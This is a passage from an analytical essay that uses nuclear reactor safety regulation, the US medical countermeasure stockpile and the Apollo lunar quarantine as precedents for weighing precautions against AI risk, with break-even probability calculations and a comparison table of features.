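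Nobody had tried the emergency cooling system on a reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small tests with an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the methods used to predict how real systems would behave had missed something important, though the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that those systems would fail.

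Walker and Wellock write that the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, because it was under pressure to license plants faster. It issued interim standards in June 1971. Critics, including some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories, thought the standards were inadequate. The AEC held public hearings that took 135 days between early 1972 and mid-1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards. It was strict enough that some manufacturers redesigned their fuel and one utility closed an older plant instead of upgrading it.

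A more realistic test came later at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, a working reactor in Idaho of about 50 megawatts, roughly a sixtieth of the heat output of a large power reactor. The AEC had planned it in the early 1960s, but poor management and a shortage of money delayed it for years. Beginning in late 1978, its operators simulated large pipe breaks with nuclear fuel in the core, and the emergency water kept the cladding well below 2,200°F. Dozens of American plants had already been running for years on the assumption that emergency water would keep the cladding cool enough.

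As with DART and the asteroids, the test was good evidence for the safeguard at a smaller scale. It did not cover everything that could go wrong in a full-size plant. Other tests showed that a pipe break could tear off insulation and that the debris could clog the screens through which the pumps draw the spilled water. The NRC had plants fix the problem.

### Estimating a failure that has not happened

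Regulators still wanted a probability, and by the late 1960s they had a better way to get one. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of a rare accident from the failure rates of the parts and actions that would have to fail together, so it works even if nobody has seen the whole accident. For example, a manufacturer can measure a pump's failure rate by testing hundreds of pumps, and a power company can look up how often its diesel generators fail to start.

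The usual tool is a fault tree, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the American missile program. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through its possible causes. If the event requires several failures together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, adding the probabilities gives a rough total.

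Suppose that a reactor's large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years on average, and that the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core. Each pump fails on 1 in 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

A break that leaves the core uncooled then happens once in 10,000 × 10,000 years, or once in 100 million years.

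Now suppose that both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions. The core goes uncooled if the supply fails, or if it works and both pumps fail anyway:

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 11/10,000.

With the shared power supply, the accident is 11 times as likely, about once in 9 million years. An analyst who overlooked the supply would underestimate the risk by that factor, even with the right failure rate for every pump. Adding a third pump would cut the risk of the original design by 99%, but it would cut the risk of the design with the shared supply by only about 9%.

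The risk that a single cause could disable all the backups together was the main issue in a dispute over whether reactors would shut down when they should. General Electric put the odds of a failure at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers, thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. He included shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the commission, called the company's estimate "nonsense". In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

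During the shutdown dispute, AEC staff adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million years of reactor operation, and one in 10 million for any single type of accident. Nobody can check such a number by waiting to see how often accidents happen, and Russell's proposal to hold AI to nuclear-style risk limits would have the same problem. To show at the usual 95% level that they met the stricter goal, even 1,000 reactors would have to run for about 30,000 years without an accident of a given type. Engineers therefore have to rely on the fault tree, and they can trust the number only as far as they trust the tree.

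### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major accident in this way. The Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. According to Wellock, the AEC's leaders hoped that it would supersede WASH-740 and persuade the public that reactors were safe. They approved the full study in 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million.

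His team had to estimate how often pipes break. American power reactors had run for fewer than 200 years in total, so the team also looked at naval and experimental reactors and at other industries. According to a later NRC review, it got its most complete data from oil and gas pipelines and adjusted them for differences in pipe length. Pipelines were not an obviously good reference class, because a gas pipeline and a reactor's coolant pipe differ in their steel, their inspections and their contents.

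The 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, and the final version in 1975 rounded it to 1 in 20,000. Experts had assumed it was closer to 1 in a million. The study still concluded that the danger to the public was small, because in most core melts the containment would hold most of the radioactive material. It also found that small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break, the accident on which regulators had spent so much effort.

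Critics objected that the data were sparse and that the study had surely missed some ways for an accident to happen. They particularly disliked its summary, which compared these uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. The NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the panel endorsed the fault-tree method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The panel could not tell whether they were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

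The record since then provides a rough check on these estimates. American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years and had one large core melt, at Three Mile Island. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 22%, so a single melt is not very surprising. At one in a million, the chance would be about half a percent. The contractor's upper limit of 1 in 500 would have meant about ten major accidents. The much-criticized study's estimate therefore fits the record better than the earlier ones.

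The worldwide record looks worse. Five large power reactors have had severe core melts in about 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Rasmussen's figure would predict only one. The actual rate is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one accident per 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. His estimate was for American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design and no containment building. The Fukushima reactors are harder to discount, because they were of an American type much like one his team had analyzed.

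### What the chosen accident left out

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let coolant escape. The leak was small, and the emergency cooling came on as designed. But the instruments did not clearly show what was happening, and the operators thought the system had too much water. They cut the emergency flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

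Preparing for a large pipe break still helped at Three Mile Island, even though it was the wrong accident, because much of the same equipment also works for a small break. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, less than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But operators have little to decide in the first minutes of a large break, while a small one gives them time to misread what is happening. The NRC had paid far more attention to hardware than to the people running it.

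The agency had also failed to use the warning from similar malfunctions at other plants. Nobody had put the reports together and passed them on. After the accident, the NRC created an office to collect and study reports of such events. It also demanded better training and control rooms. Plant owners later used risk assessments to find and make more than 500 improvements.

The designers of the Fukushima plant, on the coast of Japan, did consider tsunamis but underestimated how large one could be. The plant survived the earthquake of March 11, 2011, which cut off its outside power, and its diesel generators started. Then a tsunami about 14 meters high arrived. The owner's safety assessment had allowed for less than 6 meters. The water flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment they fed, and three reactors lost cooling and melted. Like the shared power supply in the fault tree,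 the wave disabled backups that were supposed to fail separately.

The danger was known. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* notes that in a history covering the years before 1975, David Okrent, a longtime AEC adviser, had listed floods caused by earthquakes among the hazards to address. A bounding case protects people only if it is the worst case, and tsunami size has no natural limit like the width of a pipe. To choose a bounding tsunami, the designers needed something like the astronomers' size-frequency relation, with a record long enough to include rare waves.

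### What the protection cost

Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, licensed to operate in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts of electrical capacity, or $220 a kilowatt. Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990, cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or at least $5,200 a kilowatt. Prices in general had risen more than fourfold, so after inflation Seabrook cost about five times as much per kilowatt. Yankee Rowe's owners received their operating license four years after applying to build, while Seabrook's waited 17 years.

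People disagree about how much of this was due to regulation. Plant owners complained for decades that many upgrades cost a lot and did little for safety. By 1976 the AEC and its successor had required 22 generally applicable upgrades at Humboldt Bay, a small Californian plant, and raised another 42 issues specific to its design. The current NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, blames "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" for some of today's burden. Walker and Wellock attribute the contrast between Yankee Rowe and Seabrook to technological, administrative and political changes. Comparing these two plants alone cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants also differed in size and a long delay adds interest costs whatever caused it.

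Some of the cost that people blame on excessive foresight came from responses to accidents that had happened. One of Seabrook's worst delays came from a rule, adopted by the NRC after Three Mile Island, that each plant have an evacuation plan for the area within 10 miles. The governor of Massachusetts refused to cooperate, largely because of Chernobyl. But where expensive rules led utilities to burn coal instead, the deaths from air pollution should also count against the precautions.

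The US government is now loosening the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision and told the NRC to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". On July 1, 2026, the agency published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal that would define design-basis events using "determinate and data-backed thresholds" and let companies propose alternatives to fixed safety limits. The NRC expects the whole package to save itself and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency hopes to have a final version ready for a vote around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

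Other changes have already gone further. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that in 2026 the NRC approved cutting resources by about 38% for routine safety inspections and 50% for security inspections. According to the firm, the agency also set a conditional end date for requiring designers to assess the effects of an aircraft crash, having withdrawn an earlier attempt because of public objections.

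The call for data-backed thresholds resembles the milder skeptics' demand for a credible probability. The NRC has been trying for years to supply one for a break of the largest pipe. Federal Register (2005) describes a plan to base the size of the design-basis break on how often pipes of each size are likely to fail. A panel of experts estimated those frequencies from service records and calculations of how cracks grow, and the NRC published the estimates in 2008. As of July 2026, the regulation still required plants to withstand a complete break of the largest pipe. If the agency replaces that requirement with a threshold based on frequency, the data for the largest pipe will still be mostly expert judgment.

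## Why do governments stockpile against outbreaks that have not happened?

A national medical stockpile has to cover many threats, unlike a reactor's emergency cooling, which guards against one kind of accident. People have already seen most of these threats. Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed in 2020. A government that stores masks and flu drugs is preparing for something that happens every few decades, and even the strong form of the skeptic's rule allows such preparation.

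The United States keeps vaccines, drugs and medical devices in the Strategic National Stockpile, ready for an outbreak or attack. The stockpile has supported more than 65 emergency responses, according to *Stockpile Responses*, a history by ASPR, the federal agency that runs the stockpile. The largest as of 2016 was in the 2009 flu pandemic, when it supplied antiviral drugs for 12.5 million people, according to the National Academies.

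Only part of the stockpile, most clearly the smallpox vaccine, protects against events that nobody has seen. The government also keeps a separate reserve of H5N1 bird flu vaccine in case that virus begins to spread easily between people.

### Vaccines for two absent outbreaks

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. That year its member states recommended an international vaccine reserve in case the disease came back. They had reason to worry, because in 1978 the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, where it killed a medical photographer and infected her mother.

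A tiny accidental release has happened, but nobody has seen smallpox spread through a population that has mostly lost its immunity. The United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972.

Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Russia, still hold the smallpox virus with the WHO's permission. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) recounts that WHO member states planned to destroy these samples on June 30, 1999, but have put it off ever since, partly so that scientists could use them to develop countermeasures. Governments also worry about undeclared samples. Kadlec's *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (2013) added that synthetic biology might let someone recreate the virus. Researchers now dispute whether AI could help a novice do that kind of laboratory work.

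Storing smallpox vaccine makes sense because it works even after exposure. Smallpox takes a long time to incubate, so health workers can find and vaccinate an infected person's contacts, and those people's contacts, before most of them can pass it on. This method, called ring vaccination, helped eradicate the disease. It requires vaccine at once, but an outbreak might give no warning, and manufacturers cannot make much at short notice because nobody buys the vaccine routinely.

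Before 2022 the stockpile held enough smallpox vaccine for every US resident, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Box the Pox* (2024). Some of the stockpile's reserve vaccine dates from 1956 and 1957, and officials would have to check that it still works before using it.

H5N1 is harder to prepare for because the virus that would cause the pandemic doesn't exist yet. This bird flu first killed people in Hong Kong in 1997. Nearly all the people with confirmed infections since then caught it from animals, and about half of them died, although doctors probably miss many mild cases. The US government has bought H5N1 vaccine since the mid-2000s, but it has to guess which version of the virus might start to spread, and even a well-matched vaccine may not protect everyone. American regulators approved their first H5N1 vaccine in 2007. In its main trial, only 45% of people given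 two large doses made enough antibodies to suggest protection.

Estimates of how often to expect an H5N1 pandemic depend on which past events are counted. Flu pandemics are familiar and fairly frequent, with four since 1918, or about one every 27 years, but none came from an H5 virus.

### How the United States decides what to buy

Congress started the stockpile in 1999 with $51 million. By then the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons and had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, the stockpile's budget rose from $52 million in 2001 to $645 million in 2002 (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023, *The Strategic National Stockpile*). As with asteroids, officials had begun preparing before a vivid event, but most of the money came afterward.

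Pharmaceutical companies had little reason to develop products that only a government would buy, and only while it remained worried about the threat. In 2004 Congress responded with Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to guarantee a market. The government can promise to buy a fixed quantity at a fixed price while a product is still years from approval, but it pays mostly on delivery.

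The first contract under this arrangement went to VaxGen, a small Californian company that had never licensed a vaccine. It offered $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government canceled the contract in 2006 after paying only $1.5 million. The arrangement had limited taxpayers' losses but hadn't produced a new vaccine. Congress then created an agency to support companies through the late stages of development, when many products fail.

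BioShield money can go only toward threats that the government has formally identified. The U.S. Code requires the secretary of homeland security to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and decide which threaten the population enough "to affect national security", a decision called a material threat determination. The health secretary then works out what exposure would do to public health and which countermeasures are necessary. By 2013, Kadlec writes, the government had made such determinations for 15 agents.

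For this test, officials look for evidence that someone wants to use an agent and could do so. They don't need to know how often large biological attacks happen, and there is hardly any record from which to calculate that. The evidence for anthrax was fairly strong. Governments had made weapons from it, someone had mailed it to Americans, and documents found in Afghanistan showed that al Qaeda had built a laboratory in Kandahar to produce it. The evidence that an enemy has smallpox is weaker. The National Academies describe the threat of a smallpox outbreak as "of uncertain size and scope".

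To decide how much to buy, officials imagine a particular attack and estimate how many people would need treatment. As with the engineers' design-basis accident, the severity of a plausible case sets the size of the protection. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, describes how experts from several agencies then ranked the products. They scored each one on how critical it was in an emergency, how well it worked, how many threats it covered, how easy it was to use, and how hard it was to maintain, but not on how likely an attack was.

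A skeptic who wants a credible probability has good reason to be dissatisfied with this process. The government treats the quantities it wants to stockpile as sensitive, and much of the intelligence behind a threat assessment is secret, whereas anyone can check an asteroid's orbit. Intelligence can also be wrong. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination program because of growing concern that terrorists or a hostile regime might have the virus, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). Much of that concern was about Iraq, but inspectors who searched the country after the American invasion found no smallpox weapons.

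### Approving a drug without testing it on patients

Drug companies normally show that a treatment works by giving it to sick people. They can't do this for smallpox, because nobody has it and infecting volunteers would be unethical. In 2002 Congress required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to issue a rule that would let animal tests stand in for human ones. The agency finished the rule, now called the Animal Rule, that year.

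Under the rule, the FDA can approve a product if four conditions hold:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species that scientists know is a good enough model.
- The benefit measured in the animals, usually survival, is clearly related to the benefit wanted in people.
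- Measurements of how the drug behaves in animals and people allow a choice of dose that should work in people.

The company must still test safety in human volunteers. If an outbreak occurs, the company must also study whether the product works in patients, where that is feasible and ethical.

Tecovirimat, the first drug approved for smallpox, went through this process in 2018. Researchers gave it to monkeys infected with the monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox. Most of the treated animals survived infections that killed nearly all of the untreated ones. Researchers also gave the drug to 359 healthy people to test its safety.

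Makers of the newer smallpox vaccines had a similar problem. The disease had already been eradicated, so they had to show that the vaccines protected animals and produced as strong an antibody response as the old ones. Nobody knows exactly what level of antibodies protects a person from smallpox. The *r* in the break-even formula, the share of the loss that the stockpile would prevent, is therefore itself an estimate from indirect evidence.

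### The yearly premium

A stockpile is a kind of insurance, and most of its cost comes from keeping the policy in force. If a product costs *P*, lasts *T* years and costs *S* a year to store, then its yearly cost is roughly

*P*/*T* + *S*.

Suppose a course of pills costs $70 and expires after seven years. Keeping one in stock costs $10 a year, not counting storage. If tests show that the pills last ten years, the cost falls to $7 a year. Since 1986 the Defense Department and the FDA have run a program that tests whether old batches can be used past their expiration dates.

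Stockpiled drugs and vaccines often have short shelf lives. The US Government Accountability Office gives seven years for a smallpox antiviral pill and four for an anthrax vaccine. Governments can save money by letting a supplier keep the goods, sell the oldest to hospitals and replace them with new ones. That works for common medical supplies, but no hospital needs a steady supply of smallpox vaccine. The lack of other customers also limits competition among manufacturers. Between 2015 and 2021 the US government paid one manufacturer $1.7 billion for four products. Reviewers had recommended buying all four partly to keep the production lines going.

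Over those seven years, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent nearly $3.5 billion on products against anthrax and smallpox, not counting COVID-19 relief funds. It also spent $1.6 billion on storage, transport, staff and other costs for the whole stockpile. Anthrax and smallpox accounted for about three-quarters of the purchases, so their proportional share of these other costs is $1.2 billion. Spending on the two diseases therefore came to about $670 million a year, or roughly $2 for each of 330 million Americans. The wider stockpile and Project BioShield together received about $1.8 billion in 2023, or about $5.40 per person.

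Was the $2 worth paying? Kadlec quotes an Obama administration strategy, which estimated that the economic cost of a biological attack could exceed $1 trillion. If the anthrax and smallpox supplies would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss, the break-even probability is

$670 million / (0.5 × $1 trillion) ≈ 1 in 750 a year.

The premium would be worth paying if an attack of that size happened more often than about once every 750 years. If the supplies would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the attack would have to happen about once every 150 years. The calculation leaves out the cost of research, which would raise the required frequency, and the value of the lives lost, which would lower it. Nobody knows whether the true probability is above or below the required level, so the calculation cannot show that the premium is a bargain, but at $2 a year the probability does not have to be very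 high to justify it.

Even so, the government buys less than its own experts recommend. In July 2021 the stockpile had most of the recommended types of product, but less than the recommended quantity of most of them. Kuiken and Gottron note that in 2019 HHS expected to spend $1.04 billion on anthrax and smallpox products alone in 2022. Congress gave the entire stockpile $845 million in 2022, not counting money for BioShield.

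### Smallpox supplies in the mpox outbreak

In 2022 mpox, a milder relative of smallpox formerly called monkeypox, spread through dozens of countries where it had been rare. Federal officials sent out more than a million vials of JYNNEOS, a newer vaccine they had bought in case of a smallpox outbreak. The National Academies report that two doses were between 66% and 86% effective against mpox. These estimates come from vaccination campaigns, not randomized trials, so they may partly reflect other differences between people who got vaccinated and people who didn't.

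The smallpox vaccine stockpile proved useful against a different disease, mpox, but the results were mixed. The stockpile was mostly an older vaccine containing a live virus that can multiply in the body, which can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems or eczema. JYNNEOS lacks that problem, but the government had bought it mainly for people who couldn't safely take the older vaccine, and supplies ran short in the summer of 2022. In August, the FDA allowed clinics to stretch the supply by injecting a fifth of the usual dose into the skin.

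Tecovirimat did worse. Doctors gave it to thousands of mpox patients in 2022, before anyone had completed a trial to see whether it helped. The US National Institutes of Health then sponsored a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a more severe type of mpox was spreading. *NIH Study Finds Tecovirimat (TPOXX) Antiviral For Mpox Safe* reports that the drug was safe but did not improve outcomes. A second trial, in people with the type of mpox behind the 2022 outbreak, stopped enrolling in late 2024 after an early analysis showed no benefit.

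Neither trial proves that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox. The animals received it early in an infection that was usually fatal, whereas most of the patients would have recovered anyway and many began treatment later. But these trials were the closest thing to a human test of a drug approved on animal evidence, and the drug's success in monkeys was not repeated in the patients.

### The dispute over oseltamivir

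Many governments also bought oseltamivir, a flu drug sold as Tamiflu, before the 2009 pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on it. Officials expected it to reduce serious complications and keep people out of hospital, which matters far more in a pandemic than shortening an ordinary case of flu.

The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years trying to get Roche's full trial reports on the flu drug Tamiflu. Its 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and made some people vomit. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

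Other researchers thought the review had expected too much of the trials, because most had enrolled otherwise healthy people with seasonal flu, few of whom would be hospitalized with or without treatment. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues pooled data on individual patients and counted only those with confirmed flu. They found fewer chest complications and fewer hospital admissions among those who took the drug. A foundation that had received money from Roche paid for the analysis. Studies of people already in the hospital in 2009 also linked early treatment with fewer deaths, but patients treated early may differ from the rest in other ways.

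The disagreement is about *r*, not about whether a pandemic will come. Even if a government is right about the danger, it can pay too much for a drug that does little to reduce it.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The US stockpile was poorly equipped for COVID-19. In December 2019 it held 12.6 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers from airborne viruses. During the pandemic, officials set a target of 300 million, enough for 90 days. At that rate, the December 2019 stock would have lasted less than four days.

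Most of the protective equipment in the stockpile dated from the response to the 2009 flu pandemic, which had used up much of the earlier supply. HHS repeatedly chose to buy other things instead of replacing what had been used. GAO found no purchases of protective equipment worth $1 million or more from 2015 through 2019. HHS spent about $33 million on ventilators in that period. In 2020 and 2021, the government spent about $5.5 billion on protective equipment and ventilators.

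Most of the money went to prepare for smallpox and anthrax attacks on a scale that nobody had seen, although respiratory pandemics had happened several times in living memory. The skeptic's rule would have given priority to pandemics. The spending was partly sensible, because hospitals buy masks all the time and officials could expect the market to supply them, while only governments would keep a smallpox vaccine factory open. But the market failed to supply enough masks because every country wanted them at once.

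More masks would have helped for a while, but Kuiken and Gottron think demand would probably have exceeded supply even if HHS had restored the stockpile to its earlier level, because the stockpile's managers had never planned to supply the whole country for months.

### When the precaution did the harm

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Some experts feared that it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the shot by the time officials suspended the program in December.

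The virus did not spread beyond the base, and the pandemic never came. But the vaccine was linked to cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, some of them fatal. In this syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which works out to more than 400 cases.

Acting early wasn't necessarily a mistake, because making enough vaccine took months, and waiting until the virus had spread would have left most people unprotected. But the vaccine could be made without being injected right away. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favor storing the doses until there were signs of an outbreak. That would have cost nearly as much but spared people the side effects.

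The program that Bush announced in 2002 ran into similar trouble. No smallpox had appeared by June 2003, and the National Academies write that the voluntary vaccinations had stopped by then, after cases of inflammation in and around the heart, fears that recipients might infect others with the vaccine virus, and at least three deaths.

A rough calculation shows why health officials now prefer to store smallpox vaccine rather than give it to everyone in advance. The old vaccine killed one or two people per million vaccinated for the first time. Giving it to 330 million Americans might kill 330 to 660 people, although doctors could reduce that number by excluding those at most risk. Suppose that vaccinating in advance would save 100,000 lives in an outbreak that ring vaccination could not contain. On average, it would save more lives than it took only if the chance of such an outbreak while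 immunity lasted was above a threshold of between 1 in 300 and 1 in 150. With a stockpile, officials can wait for evidence that an outbreak has begun before vaccinating people, but protection then starts later.

### Canceled contracts for faster vaccines

Governments would need smaller vaccine stockpiles if manufacturers could make the right vaccine quickly after an outbreak began. This was part of the appeal of messenger RNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. A company can keep much of its production process and change the genetic instructions to match a new virus. For H5N1, governments would then have less need to guess which strain will spread. Kuiken and Gottron caution that the stockpile will still be necessary until such methods are proven, and the National Academies are unsure how well messenger RNA would work against smallpox and its relatives.

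In May 2025 HHS canceled its support for an H5N1 vaccine that Moderna was developing with this technology, for which the government had promised the company more than $700 million. In August the department said it would wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine researchers disputed this, pointing to the deaths and severe illness that the COVID-19 vaccines had prevented. In December the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, agreed to help pay for the final trial of Moderna's H5N1 vaccine.

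## Which features made these precautions acceptable?

Explaining why people accepted a precaution is different from showing that they were right to. The comet that hit Jupiter helps explain why Congress paid for asteroid surveys, and the anthrax letters of 2001 help explain why it paid for a larger stockpile of smallpox vaccine. These events do much less to justify the precautions, because they were poor evidence of how likely a kilometer-size asteroid impact or a smallpox outbreak was.

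The precedent argument needs precautions that were justified, since a skeptic can always reply that governments waste money. President Bush's smallpox vaccinations, for example, are a precedent but not a good one to imitate. So a feature that only explains why a precaution won political support is no reason to adopt one for AI. A feature can help justify a precaution only if it is relevant to a quantity in the break-even formula (the probability, the loss, the share of the risk removed or the cost), or to what to do when one of those quantities is unknown.

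### Eight features of the three precedents

Eight features seem to matter in at least one of the three cases:

| Feature | Asteroid search | Safeguards against a large pipe break | Smallpox vaccine stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes, from physics, craters and smaller impacts | Yes, from physics and tests | Yes for the disease, less so for how it would return |
| Estimable frequency | Yes, roughly | No at first; still mostly expert judgment | No |
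| Severe or irreversible loss | Up to most of humanity | Possibly thousands of deaths | An epidemic among people with little immunity |
| Lead time longer than warning | Yes, for an asteroid nobody has found | Yes; a break may give no warning | Yes; production is slow |
| Safeguard testable in advance | Partly; NASA moved a small asteroid in 2022 | Partly; tests at reduced scale | Partly; animal tests, antibodies and the old vaccine's record |
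| Bounded cost | Yes | No | Yes, but it recurs |
| Who bears the cost | Taxpayers, mostly American | Plant owners and their customers | Taxpayers |
| Point at which enough has been done | Yes; 90% of asteroids above a set size | Yes for the pipe break, no for the whole plant | Yes in doses, but they expire |

A feature cannot be a requirement if people were right to accept a precaution that lacked it. An estimable frequency is therefore not required, because engineers designed for the large pipe break, and officials bought smallpox vaccine, without a usable frequency estimate. A skeptic who insists on a credible probability must either reject both precautions or accept that an expert's unquantified judgment is credible enough.

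Having a probability estimate doesn't settle much either. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of global catastrophes. It includes two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on flu would start a pandemic, which came from the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

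Nuclear safeguards show that a precaution doesn't need a bounded cost either, at least to be politically acceptable. Regulators kept requiring upgrades for decades, and nobody in 1965 could have told a plant's owner what they would cost in total. It is less clear that accepting this open-ended cost was justified. The cost may be one reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. If so, the safeguards helped to end the activity they were meant to make safe, which makes them an awkward precedent for AI.

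In all three cases, spending began before anyone had fully tested the safeguard, but the people in charge had indirect evidence that it would work. The evidence was strongest for smallpox vaccine, which had already helped eradicate the disease. This suggests that a precaution can be accepted without a realistic test beforehand, as long as there is some reason to expect it to work.

Knowing who pays for a precaution mainly helps explain whether it is adopted. A taxpayer who pays a couple of dollars a year for a stockpile has little reason to organize against it, whereas reactor owners had large bills to complain about. Who pays also matters somewhat for fairness, because a reactor's owner creates the danger that the safeguards reduce, while nobody is responsible for the danger from an asteroid.

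Lead time affects when to act more than whether to act. In the 1976 swine flu program, slow production was a reason to make the vaccine early, but not to inject it early. A precaution can also be acceptable without a stopping point, as long as someone can tell how much protection the money has bought. Stockpiled vaccine has to be replaced when it expires, and NASA moved from looking for 1 km asteroids to looking for 140-meter ones.

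That leaves the mechanism and the severity of the loss, which all three cases had. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that severity lowers the standard of evidence, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. The principle agrees with the break-even formula, in which a larger *L* means a smaller *p\**. But the principle gives no way to tell a small but real risk from an imaginary one, and anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to make the threshold tiny.

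### A sample chosen for success

These three precautions are a biased sample. People who want to defend AI precautions choose precedents that look prudent, while skeptics choose ones that look foolish. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun listed old alarms about writing, the printing press and trains, all of which now look silly. The alarms about asbestos, however, proved correct. Examples selected because of how they turned out can't show either side how often warnings are right.

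The historical record is also selective. Beard and colleagues point out that it omits events that nobody would have survived to record, an effect called the anthropic shadow. A society's record can therefore contain no catastrophes of the worst kind even if such catastrophes are common.

There is no complete list of the unobserved catastrophes people have worried about, so we can't sample them at random. A more modest approach is to look for counterexamples to conclusions drawn from the first three cases. An accepted precaution with weak evidence behind it would show that strong evidence isn't always required, and a well-understood danger on which governments spend little would show that good evidence doesn't always lead to action.

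### Quarantine for lunar germs

When the crew of Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA kept them in isolation until August 10 in case they had brought back a lunar microbe against which life on Earth had no defense. Scientists at a laboratory in Houston exposed mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar material to see whether any fell ill. NASA repeated the quarantine for Apollo 12 and 14, found no sign of life, and ended the practice in 1971.

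Nobody knew how often an outbreak of disease from the Moon would occur, or had any prospect of finding out. The mechanism was only partly understood. People knew that a new disease can devastate a population without immunity, but most scientists doubted that anything lived on the Moon. This evidence was much weaker than what engineers had about coolant pipes. The precaution was also much cheaper, and took only a few weeks of the astronauts' time and a small part of the budget of a program that cost about $25 billion.

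The quarantine had a serious flaw. After the capsule landed in the Pacific, a swimmer opened the hatch to hand the crew their isolation suits, and any microbe in the cabin could have escaped then. NASA could have avoided this by lifting the closed capsule onto the ship, but it didn't want to risk the crew in a difficult lift. So *r* may have been close to zero for a germ that could live in seawater. This makes the quarantine a poor model of a justified precaution, even if the reasons for wanting one were sound.

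### Asilomar and the easing of its rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that if they put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments.

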